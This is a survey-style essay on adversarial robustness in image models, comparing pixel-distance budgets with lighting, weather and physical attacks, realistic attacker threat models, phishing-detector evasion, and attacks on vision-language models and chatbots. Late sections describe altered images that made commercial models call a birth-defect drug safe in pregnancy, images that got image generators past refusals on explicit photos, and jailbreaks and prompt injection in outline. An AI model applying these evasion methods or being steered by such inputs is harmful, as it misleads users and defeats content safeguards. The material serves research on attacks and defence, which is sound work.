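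The simplest change adds the same amount b to all n values of a picture. Its ℓ∞ size is b and its ℓ2 size is b√n. Brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by 5 of the 255 levels is within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but its ℓ2 size is about 1.09, more than twice the budget of 0.5. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, brightening by a single level has an ℓ2 size of about 1.52. A fixed ℓ∞ budget allows the same brightening at every resolution, but a fixed ℓ2 budget allows less as the resolution grows, even though the same brightening looks no different to a viewer.

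Changing the exposure multiplies the pixel values, so the brightest pixels change most. If the picture contains pure white, a budget of 8/255 allows the values to fall by only about 3%. Cameras typically adjust exposure in thirds of a stop, and reducing it by one third removes about a fifth of the light. Because image files store brightness on a curve, the stored values fall by only about 10%, but that is three times what the budget allows. Halving the light lowers a mid-grey pixel by about 34 levels, compared with the 8 allowed.

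Other lighting changes have their own formulas. Gamma mapping, a common way to correct exposure, replaces each value x with x^γ, which leaves black and white alone and moves the values in between. A colour cast changes red, green and blue by different amounts. A shadow darkens only part of the picture and so adds an edge that wasn't there before. For a uniformly mid-grey colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the sizes are:

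| Change | ℓ∞ (budget 0.031) | ℓ2 (budget 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 levels | 0.008 | 0.43 |
| Add 5 levels | 0.020 | 1.09 |
| Add 8 levels of red only | 0.031 | 1.00 |
| Gamma of 1.4 | 0.12 | 6.7 |
| Shadow that halves the values in a quarter of the picture | 0.25 | 6.9 |
| Halve every value | 0.25 | 13.9 |

Only the first change fits both budgets. The last, which halves the pixel values, is by far the largest under ℓ2 but hardly affects what a picture shows. Doubling the values restores the original, except that storing the halved values in an 8-bit file merges neighbouring pairs of levels.

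Clipping destroys information. Pixel values can't exceed 1, so doubling a picture's values turns pixels at 0.6 and 0.9 both pure white, and darkening the picture afterwards can't separate them. This can happen even when the change stays inside the ball. For example, on a 0–255 scale, brightening the whole picture by 5 levels erases faint writing at level 250 on a white page at level 255. Whether the true label survives a lighting change therefore depends on which details are lost, and the size of the change is a poor guide to that.

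### The same budget under a different exposure

Relighting also changes how much an attacker can do with a fixed budget. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues made versions of CIFAR-10 with gammas from 0.6 to 1.4. They trained and tested separate networks on each version, so no network faced unfamiliar lighting. Accuracy barely changed with gamma under standard training, but under adversarial training at 8/255, both ordinary and robust accuracy varied a great deal.

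A second experiment pushed colour values towards 0 or 1, which makes pictures look garish but leaves the objects recognizable. At a moderately strong setting, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while their accuracy on unattacked pictures fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Pulling the values towards the middle lowered robust accuracy to 33.0%. The accuracy of normally trained networks changed little until the colour shift became extreme.

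Part of the reason is probably that relighting increases some contrasts and reduces others, while the budget stays the same. Suppose two neighbouring dark patches have the values 0.10 and 0.15. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can erase the edge between them by raising one and lowering the other, which removes any difference up to 16/255, or 0.063. A gamma of 0.6 changes the patches to 0.25 and 0.32, and the attacker can no longer remove the difference, which is now 0.069. Bright patches at 0.85 and 0.90 move closer together under the same mapping and become easier to merge.

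Robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore depends partly on how the pictures were exposed and processed. Ding and colleagues warn that a training method that gives good robustness on one data set may not on a slightly different version with the same content. This also weakens the case for a customary budget, because 8/255 doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of visible change.

### Fog, frost and noise on average

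Most tests of natural changes drop the budget and apply a fixed list of alterations. The best-known list is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied to the ImageNet validation pictures. It has 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity:

- noise: Gaussian noise (as in dim light), shot noise (from the random arrival of light) and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels)
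- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression

The corruptions don't depend on the model under test. If c is a corruption drawn at random, the score estimates

E_c [ share of test pictures with f(c(x)) = y ]

which is an average and not a worst case. To make easy and hard corruptions comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the network of 2012. The average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, on which AlexNet scores 100% by definition and lower is better.

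ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. It made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on unaltered pictures (23.9% against 43.5%) and 57% as many on brightened ones, so it kept nearly all of its advantage when brightness changed. The ratio rose to 66% in fog, 71% under changed contrast, 78% in snow and 89% behind frosted glass. Brightening a picture is a very large change by pixel distance, but it is among the least harmful in practice.

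Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how far accuracy falls from its level on unaltered pictures. ResNet-50's loss was 105% of AlexNet's, and they concluded that robustness itself had barely improved. This is a little harsh, since a more accurate model has more accuracy to lose. If a corruption blotted out every picture completely, AlexNet would lose about 56 percentage points and ResNet-50 about 76, even though no model could classify the pictures.

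Larger networks did better even in 2019, and the best current ones have improved much further. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision model with 7 billion parameters, trained on images without human labels. With a simple classifier trained on top, it scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is again better. Its predecessor DINOv2 scored 24.1, and the other large models in the comparison ranged from 22.7 to 40.0. The 19.6 isn't strictly comparable with the 76.7 from 2019, because the input sizes differ and the scoring may too, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

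Small models still struggle with harder sets of corruptions. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small vision transformers that had been sped up by processing fewer patches. At the highest severity, they averaged 47% to 51% accuracy on ten newer corruptions and 41% to 43% on another twelve. Accuracy was 51% to 54% under the rippling light patterns that water casts, but only about 16% when errors had damaged the image data.

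Some of those errors may be unavoidable. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing", and note that fog hides an object more often than brightness does. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering image models, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often obscures the object too much for classification to be practical. The scores still use the original image's label at every severity, without a small distance between the two images to justify it, so a tester has to look at the images to see where the label no longer applies.

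The problem is worse for small images, because fog or blur can completely obscure a 32-by-32 image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, reports that results on images of that size do not predict robustness on larger ones. Results on CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32 images and is used in much of the research on pixel budgets, are therefore a poor guide to robustness to weather.

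### The worst lighting an attacker can find

Average performance over corruptions is a poor measure of robustness to an attacker who can choose among them. Suppose a random setting of fog fools a model on 3% of tries and the tries are independent. An attacker who can try 50 settings would then succeed 78% of the time. Real tries on one picture aren't independent, since some pictures are easy under every setting, so only an experiment can show how much more often the attacker succeeds than a random setting does.

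In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang ran such an experiment with 24 transformations on ImageNet. For each picture and each transformation, they drew 50 random settings from a limited range and kept the most damaging one. They searched at random because gradients didn't help find damaging settings, as Engstrom and colleagues had found for rotations. A ResNet-50 that classified 68.4% of unaltered pictures correctly averaged 21.4% accuracy over the 24 attacks. The researchers then trained a network on pictures that had each undergone one randomly chosen transformation.

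| Group | Ordinary network | Trained on all 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric (8) | 21.0% | 42.0% |
| Noise (6) | 14.6% | 52.7% |
| Blur (5) | 28.8% | 57.0% |
| Brightness, gamma and contrast (2) | 33.7% | 55.8% |
| Snow, clouds and fog (3) | 15.7% | 48.6% |

(The paper's text attributes the first column to a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but these figures reproduce the overall average of 21.4% for the full set, so the two lists seem to have been swapped.)

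Lighting was the least effective group of attacks and weather nearly the most effective, which fits the ImageNet-C results. The ordinary network was trained without data augmentation, not even the usual random crops, so the first column probably exaggerates the weakness of networks in normal use. Sehwag and colleagues limited the range of settings to protect picture quality, but settings that are mild for most pictures can still hide a small object in a few, and an attacker who keeps the worst of 50 will tend to find those few.

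Training on one kind of change protected mainly against that kind. A network trained on one weather effect gained an average of 9 percentage points against the other weather effects, but lost 3 against changes of lighting. A network trained on blur lost 6 points against changes of lighting. On the ten-class subset, a network trained on all 24 transformations still scored 0% against small ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255. Adding such perturbations to the training raised this to 64% and lowered scores on the other attacks by only 1 to 5 points, so a model can learn to withstand both kinds of change, but only if it is trained on both.

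#### One colour rule for every pixel

An attacker can also design a recolouring for one particular picture. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi let the attacker choose one function that maps each colour to a new colour across the whole picture. If one pure red pixel becomes orange, all pure red pixels become the same orange. Object outlines and shading mostly survive, so the change can be larger than pixel-by-pixel noise before people notice it.

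To keep the picture plausible, the attacker limits how far each colour can move in brightness or hue and requires similar colours to move in similar ways. The attacker measures these movements in CIELUV, a colour space in which pairs of colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people. The program stores new colours only for a grid of points in this space, fills in the rest by interpolation, and adjusts the stored colours by gradient descent until the model makes a mistake.

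This attack, called ReColorAdv, reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 3.0%. Combined with other attacks, it reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 3.6%. Converting pictures to greyscale first didn't help, because the classifier became less accurate both with and without an attack.

Laidlaw and Feizi also prove that combining a lighting change with a small perturbation produces pictures that neither can produce alone. For example, a grey image might have two pixels, both at 0.50, and an attacker might be allowed to scale the exposure by up to 20% and change each pixel by up to 0.03. Darkening by 20% gives 0.40 and 0.40, and the small perturbation can turn these into 0.43 and 0.37. The perturbation alone is too small to produce that picture from the original, and an exposure change alone can't produce it because it keeps equal pixels equal. A model that withstands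 each kind of change separately may therefore fail against the two together.

#### Shadows and projectors

An attacker with access to the scene can relight part of a real object. Lovisotto and colleagues fooled recognition systems in 2021 by projecting light onto objects, and Zhong and colleagues did so in 2022 by casting shadows on traffic signs. A projector can only add light, so it works best in dim surroundings, while a shadow needs a strong light source to block. Neither attack is small by pixel distance, but people see shadows and patches of light all the time, so a passer-by may notice the change without suspecting anything. Such an attacker is limited by what looks normal in the scene, which pixel distance doesn't measure.

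### Getting a small perturbation through a camera

Standard attacks produce perturbations that fit easily within a budget. But if the attacker can't upload a file, those perturbations must still work after being printed and captured by a camera under the room's lighting.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed attacked ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light. Software used codes printed in the corners of each page to find and crop the pictures, then passed them to the classifier. Each test used 102 randomly chosen pictures. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, a version that repeats it in steps of one pixel level, and a third that steps towards the label the network considers least likely. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that stopped working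 after the picture was printed and photographed.

| Attack and largest change per value | Accuracy, digital file | Accuracy, photograph | Attacks destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 16 levels | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| One step, 2 levels | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Repeated steps, 16 levels | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps, 2 levels | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% |
| Least likely label, 16 levels | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
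| Least likely label, 2 levels | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% |

The network correctly classified 66% to 80% of the photographed clean pictures, depending on the batch. The most effective attack on the digital files was one of the least effective once printed, and the simplest attack survived best. Careful attacks rely on exact relationships between pixel values, which printing and photography disturb. Selecting pictures on which the attack had made the network confidently wrong did not always help. For the attack that used repeated steps, with changes of up to 16 levels, the share of adversarial pictures that no longer fooled the network after being printed and photographed rose from 40.4% to 60.0% with this selection.

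Changes in lighting undid few of the attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues altered the attacked images in software, changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and repeated-step attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-label attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the repeated-step attacks. A simple example suggests why. Suppose the perturbation along a row of pixels is +8, −8, +8, −8. Halving the exposure leaves +4, −4, +4, −4, which is the same pattern at half strength on a picture that is also half as bright. Averaging neighbouring pixels, as blur does, cancels the perturbation.

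#### Planning for many conditions at once

Kurakin and colleagues had made no effort to prepare their attacks for the camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included the viewing conditions in the search itself. Let t be a random draw of viewpoint, lighting and camera noise, and let t(x) be the picture the camera would then record of an object with surface pattern x. For a chosen wrong label y′, the method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered pattern x′ that

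maximises E_t [ log P(y′ | t(x′)) ] − λ · E_t [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

The first term rewards patterns that the classifier mislabels under most conditions. The second penalises visible differences, weighted by λ and measured by d, the distance in a colour space matched to human vision. At each step, the program draws a batch of conditions, computes the gradient for each and moves x′ in the average direction. The same averaging approach defeated random cropping as a defence.

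The distance in the second term is between the altered and unaltered objects under the same conditions. A photograph of the altered object in dim light may be extremely far, pixel by pixel, from one taken in bright light, but it must stay close to a photograph of the unaltered object in the same dim light. The minimal-change premise is therefore compatible with large natural changes, provided that the tester applies the same natural change to both objects.

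Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. The designs allowed for any rotation, lighting between half and double strength, errors of up to 30% in each printed colour, and camera noise. The team then took 100 photographs of each object from many angles.

| Object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Right |
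|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Unaltered prints of the two objects were recognized every time. In simulation, 200 altered objects received the attacker's label from an average of 83.4% of viewpoints.

Athalye and colleagues report that the perturbation has to be larger to work across a wider range of conditions, and that a wide enough range makes the attack impossible. Some of their alterations are plainly visible, although they say that the objects always remain identifiable. An attacker who wants to be reliable in the real world therefore has a reason not to look for the smallest change. The experiment also gave the attacker complete knowledge of the classifier and involved only two printed objects, so it shows that such objects are possible but does not measure how often an attack on an unknown system would work.

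### Camera shake and turned objects

A moving camera produces errors even when nobody has planned an attack or printed anything. Hendrycks and Dietterich made sequences of more than 30 frames in which each frame differs slightly from the one before. When the picture gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18 gave different labels to neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

For *Catastrophic Child's Play*, Ho, Leung and colleagues flew a drone around 460 objects from 23 ImageNet classes and took 30 pictures from each of eight directions. Pictures from the same direction differ only because the drone moved slightly as it hovered, which the researchers call camera shake. The object's pose changes between directions, and an attacker could produce that change just by turning the object around.

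To find out which changes people notice, the researchers showed online participants a picture for three quarters of a second, had them count coloured dots as a distraction, and then showed a second picture for the same length of time. Some participants had to say whether it was the same picture, others whether it showed the same object.

| Second picture | "Same picture" | "Same object" |
|---|---|---|
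| Identical | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Camera shake | 72.4% | 91.6% |
| Another pose | 7.5% | 81.5% |
| Different object | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Ho and colleagues argue from this that whether people can perceive a change depends on the context. People could spot many of the camera movements they missed from memory if they had both pictures side by side and unlimited time. A picture of a telephone after it has been turned is obviously different, but it still shows a telephone, so the change doesn't matter for object recognition. Under their second question, a change is small if it makes no difference to the task, however many pixels it alters.

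They then tested three older networks, including ResNet34, on the changed pictures that people had accepted as the same object. Networks trained on ImageNet recognized 73.7% of the pictures with camera shake and 47.2% of those in a new pose. When an attacker could pick the worst of five pictures, recognition fell to 51.3% and 33.0%. None of the eight defences they tried, including training on gradient-sign examples and on random rotations, made much difference, but training on drone pictures of other objects, taken from all eight directions, raised recognition to 87.1% and 79.1%.

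The question favours the people in this comparison. They had just seen the object from the front, so they could recognize its back by its colour or material, whereas the network had only the second picture. Ho and colleagues assume that people would have named every accepted picture correctly. A fairer test would show the turned object to people who hadn't seen it before and ask them to name it.

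## Deliberate attackers and what limits them

Fog and hovering drones cause errors that nobody wanted. Attackers cause errors on purpose, but their purpose doesn't determine the size of the change. All four combinations of intent and size occur:

| | Small by pixel distance | Large by pixel distance |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to cause an error | A panda picture perturbed so that a network labels it a gibbon | A pirated boxing match, cropped and re-filmed from a television screen to get past a copyright filter |
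| Natural | A room that brightens by 2 of 255 levels | A stop sign that the wind has blown over |

An attacker's intent often isn't visible in an image. A stop sign that a vandal pushed over can look exactly like one the wind blew over.

Attackers are limited by what they want, what it costs and who is watching. If an attacker submits x′, the expected profit is

P(x′) · G(x′) − C(x′)

where P is the probability that x′ gets past the model and any people who check it, G is the gain if it does, and C is the cost of making it. The distance from an original matters only if it affects one of these three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pirate can earn $1,000 from streaming a match. A barely visible perturbation costs $40 to compute and gets past the filter 60% of the time, for an expected profit of $560. A crude crop costs $1, puts off a tenth of the viewers and gets past the filter 90%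 of the time, for an expected profit of $809. This pirate should crop.

### Five degrees of freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit.

| Category | Starting point | Requirement | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input | People can't tell the result from the starting point | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input | It still shows the same thing | Pirated boxing match |
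| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It looks like a real input to people | Disguised face |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a certain kind of content, or still does its job | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Only the first two categories require an original input. A spammer can create an image advertisement from scratch, so there is no original image to measure a perturbation against.

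The people who see the input may support the attacker, oppose the attacker or be neutral. Viewers of a pirated match want the attack to succeed, so they tolerate odd cropping or a large added border. Pirates have also hidden films inside 360-degree videos. When someone tries to get compromising pictures of a particular person past a social network's filter, the people who see them are neutral, but they must still be able to recognize the victim. A security guard opposes the attacker, who must therefore avoid arousing suspicion.

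Suppose cameras search a building for members of a banned group, while guards check only that visitors show their faces and behave normally. Any member of the group may try to enter, in any disguise that passes for a real face. Without the guards, they could wear anything. It doesn't matter how much the disguise changes the attacker's face, because nobody compares the disguised face with the undisguised one.

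The limits on an attacker can depend on small details of the product. An attacker might hide a command to a voice assistant in a voicemail or a television advertisement, so that a listener hears nothing odd. But the listener will still find out if the assistant confirms the order aloud, and the attacker doesn't need to disguise the command at all if nobody is home.

#### Malware that has to keep working

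A malware author needs a program that still runs and does its damage, but some defences assume that the attacker starts from a random malicious program and changes only a few of the features the detector extracts. Gilmer and colleagues find this implausible, because malware authors can alter code in a vast number of ways and already produce viruses that encrypt their contents and vary the decryption routine.

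The number of changes is a poor measure of what limits an attacker. One wrong byte can stop a program from running, while re-encrypting part of it changes nearly every byte of that part and leaves the program's function intact. Pierazzi and colleagues made the related point in 2020 that real attackers change the object itself, such as a program, rather than the list of numbers a detector derives from it. A small change to that list may not correspond to any working program.

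*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that the features used by network intrusion detectors are highly correlated and constrained, which limits how attackers can change them. For example, an attacker can't change the number of packets and the number of bytes independently of the average packet size. Outsiders also can't normally see the model's gradients or query it.

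### Knocking over the stop sign

Papers on small perturbations often warn that someone could subtly alter a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. These attacks take less effort and no knowledge of machine learning. Knocking the sign over also works under different lighting, from different angles and after the image is resized, all of which can make a subtle perturbation fail. The alterations in the best-known experiments were also conspicuous.

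Designers of self-driving cars must already plan for signs that have fallen over or were never put up, and for pedestrians with road signs printed on their shirts. A classifier that withstands tiny perturbations but recognizes fewer ordinary signs would not obviously make the car safer.

This argument shows that a subtle attack is rarely the easiest, but such an attack can still do harm. Drivers may report a missing sign, and somebody will put it back, while a sign that looks normal to people but confuses self-driving cars could stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety sometimes strengthens an attack, but they deny that an attacker has to be subtle.

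Two other common examples are weaker. A driver could alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person may review the photograph, and another driver who wrongly receives the fine can challenge it. A spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would make it unreadable to the reviewer too. Someone could also perturb a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. A bank clerk who looks at the cheque will see the true amount and reverse the payment, but an ordinary forgery may fool both the machine and the clerk.

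After going through such cases, Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they could not find a compelling example in which the attacker needed an indistinguishable perturbation.

### Attacking without changing anything

An attacker can also submit ordinary inputs and wait for the model to get one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The attack doesn't alter the inputs, so it stays within any limit on perturbation size, and it succeeds against any model that makes errors on its test set.

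The CIFAR-10 network from 2023 with 71.07% robust accuracy classifies 93.27% of unaltered pictures correctly. An attacker who submits random test pictures needs about 15 on average to find an error, and has an even chance of finding one within ten. The average would be 25 against an undefended network with 96% accuracy, so the defence makes this attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that anything that increases test error should count as making a system less secure, unless the designers can show otherwise for the attackers they expect.

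Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that says whether a picture shows a hot dog, have fooled it with many objects. The examples collected from them include a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These users presumably had no special training, and they didn't know how the model worked.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with this part, and the paper includes his dissent. He argues that an academic test set doesn't necessarily resemble the conditions in which a model will be used. For security, he says, the number of errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. For example, the pictures produced by the fast gradient sign method are a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, but most undefended models get them wrong with very high probability, and anyone with the gradient can make more.

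Both sides seem right about different attackers. The test set attack is enough for someone who will accept any error on any input, but it is much less useful to someone who needs a particular result. If the 2023 network's errors were spread evenly over the ten labels, an attacker who wanted something wrongly labelled "truck" would need about 150 random pictures. An attacker who needs to get one particular photograph past a filter can't use random pictures at all, but can make a perturbation for that photograph.

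### What real attackers do

At a 2022 research seminar, several people from industry said that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector for phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers found tricks known for decades in a small subset of the rest.

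The sample may miss the most successful attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector of this type as sending only pages with middling scores to the experts, so a page that an attacker had optimized until the detector confidently passed it would never reach them. Public incident reports have a similar gap, since victims can't report an attack they haven't noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues prepared a conference slide on whether real attackers compute gradients, and their answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)", is a fair reading of their evidence.

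A larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also found mostly visible tricks. It tested detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023. Six detectors missed an average of 38.6% of the 312,355 pages that imitated brands the detectors had learned.

Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures by hand and identified 13 kinds of visible manipulation. One page spelled Facebook's logo in capitals and in another font. Others had no logo, so detectors that rely on logos had nothing to compare. Some failures occurred without any manipulation because the detectors' lists of logos were out of date. When the researchers added newer versions, the average miss rate fell to 33.8%, and one detector's success rate rose from 74.5% to 88.0%. They also tested subtle perturbations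 that they had made themselves, which worked against several detectors.

Yuan and colleagues reported in 2019 that other illegal advertisers, who sold sexual services and content, also altered their promotional pictures to evade filters, and that people could easily see the distortions.

#### How much users will overlook

A phishing page has to convince its victim as well as evade the detector. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of 18 phishing pages that had got past one company's detector, plus two genuine pages. Participants, who didn't know the study was about phishing, rated how much they agreed that each screenshot showed a popular brand's page, from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree).

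The phishing pages scored about 4 on average, and the first five about 4.5. A fake Netflix page that the researchers judged to look nothing like the original still scored about 2.8 among men and 3.3 among women. People who knew a brand were slightly easier to deceive than people who didn't.

These averages are weak evidence about phishing in general. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made, and the researchers deliberately included both good and bad imitations. The participants also judged screenshots without the context in which a real victim would see the page. But the results do show that an imitation can be "non-suspicious" while far from "indistinguishable" from the genuine page. The victim doesn't have the genuine page for comparison, so the imitation only has to look plausible.

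#### What attacks cost

Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of test inputs the attacker sends. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few tests as possible. The winning team used 320 tests but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. An attacker with little time might prefer the third-placed team's method.

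Researchers rarely count this human effort. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

Deployed systems are also harder to attack in ways that a test on a single model misses. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many test inputs, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The result is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found a similar gap for image classifiers. Papers had reported success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 test inputs, but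 the attacks worked less well on real cloud services.

Attackers who don't compute gradients can still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could make random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat. A test that uses gradients may therefore still approximate a patient attacker reasonably well, but this doesn't settle whether that attacker would keep the changes small.

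### When a small change pays

The strongest argument for making small changes is that subtle attacks can last longer and are easier to deny. If a crude attack earns $100 a day but is stopped after two days, it earns $200, while a subtle one that earns $40 a day for 30 days earns $1,200. An attacker whose altered picture looks normal can also claim that the machine made a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues mention both advantages, but point out that an attacker who can't achieve an indistinguishable change may still succeed with a visible one.

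Human review can help or hurt an attacker who makes small changes. A guard who looks only for suspicious objects will let an inconspicuous one through. But a bank clerk who reads the amount on the cheque will correct the machine's error, because the small change has left the true label intact. So small changes are most useful where people see the input but rely on the machine to interpret it.

Vision-language models have made this situation common, because people ask them whether a news photograph is genuine or a medicine is safe. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered pictures so that people would see one thing and the model would respond to another. They made the alterations with public image models and well-known methods, mostly within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and tested them on commercial systems they couldn't inspect.

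In one test, researchers altered eight photographs of historical events so that public models would represent them similarly to the phrase "fake news", then asked six systems five times each whether the event was real. In another, they made 90 pictures by altering pictures of ten celebrities so that each would pass for each of the other nine.

| System | Called the event fake | Named the attacker's chosen celebrity | Failed to name the right celebrity |
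|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | refuses | refuses |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | refuses | refuses |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |

(The paper's text says that every system except Claude was fooled in most cases, but Qwen's rate is just under half.)

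In a more dangerous example, the researchers altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that causes birth defects, so that models would identify it as a prenatal supplement. Five systems called it safe during pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized it and gave a warning. The user can still see the real box, but they are asking because they don't know whether the medicine is safe, so nothing in the picture would make them doubt the answer.

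An attacker who controls everything a model sees still cannot choose all of its answers. If the model can look up the news, no picture will make it name a living billionaire when asked "Who died today?" But the attacker can show readers a headline about the billionaire's death, make the model see a photograph of the billionaire, and ask it "Who is this?" The model names the billionaire, and readers take the answer as confirmation of the death.

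Zhang and colleagues argue that the harm here is possible because the changes are imperceptible. This is the strongest candidate so far for the case that Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find, but it doesn't quite fit their description. The attacker chooses the picture, and readers usually have no unaltered copy to compare it with, so a non-suspicious picture would be enough for most of these attacks. The medicine picture used a budget of 32/255, which is large enough for viewers to notice the change. Famous photographs come closer to requiring indistinguishability, since a reader might know the original or look it up. So does a seller's product picture that an auditor may later inspect for signs of tampering.

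This attacker needs the model's output to differ from what people see in the image. A small pixel perturbation can achieve that, but so can an image-scaling attack, which changes some pixels by the full range of values. The example therefore justifies a limit on how noticeable a change is to people, but gives less support to a fixed limit on pixel changes.

In another of their experiments, three image generators refused to turn ten explicit photographs into cartoons. The researchers then made 100 altered versions, which the generators accepted in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the generator and the type of alteration. The attacker here wants people to recognize the explicit content, so the alterations can be noticeable as long as they preserve it.

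All of these were laboratory tests on systems current in spring 2026, and the researchers chose the pictures by hand. A real attacker might succeed more often, because they can test many pictures in private and publish only those that work. The experiments show that such attacks are feasible, but not that anyone has carried them out.

### Attacks on language models

Most attacks on chatbots and other language models do not start from an original input that the attacker alters. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to give help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, so that it follows them instead of the user's request. Researchers judge both by whether the model gave the forbidden help or carried out the planted instructions.

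If a model gives dangerous help, it hardly matters how many words the attacker changed from the plain version of the forbidden request, though a tester could count them. The attacker can also write a new request from scratch. The attacker needs to stay unnoticed only in some cases, such as the pictures with hidden commands that Trail of Bits demonstrated, where the user must not see the instructions.

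Attackers may not need elaborate methods. Zhang and colleagues mention that in late 2025 users prompted Grok to generate millions of sexual deepfakes, mainly of women, and that the platform X then tightened its moderation. The harm came from what the model produced and did not depend on how much a request differed from some harmless original.

Judging attacks by outcome is more realistic but less exact. Anyone can compute whether a perturbation exceeds 8/255, but two people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful or merely vague. Even in the historical-photograph test, where the question was fairly simple, Zhang and colleagues used another language model to decide which answers counted as successes. Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that security problems with language models are less clearly defined than the older problem of small perturbations, and harder to solve and evaluate.

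### Whether an attack is likely

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), the philosopher Jonathan Vandenburgh argues that it isn't enough to ask whether an attacker could fool a model. Vandenburgh starts from the idea that we know something only if our belief could not easily have been wrong, so errors count against knowledge if they occur in situations close to the actual one.

Closeness in this sense differs from pixel distance. A patient could easily have stood a few centimetres to the left, and the resulting x-ray could be far from the actual one pixel by pixel. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's x-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's, the pixel distance between the copy and the infected patient's x-ray would be zero, but this could not easily happen in a hospital with secure records.

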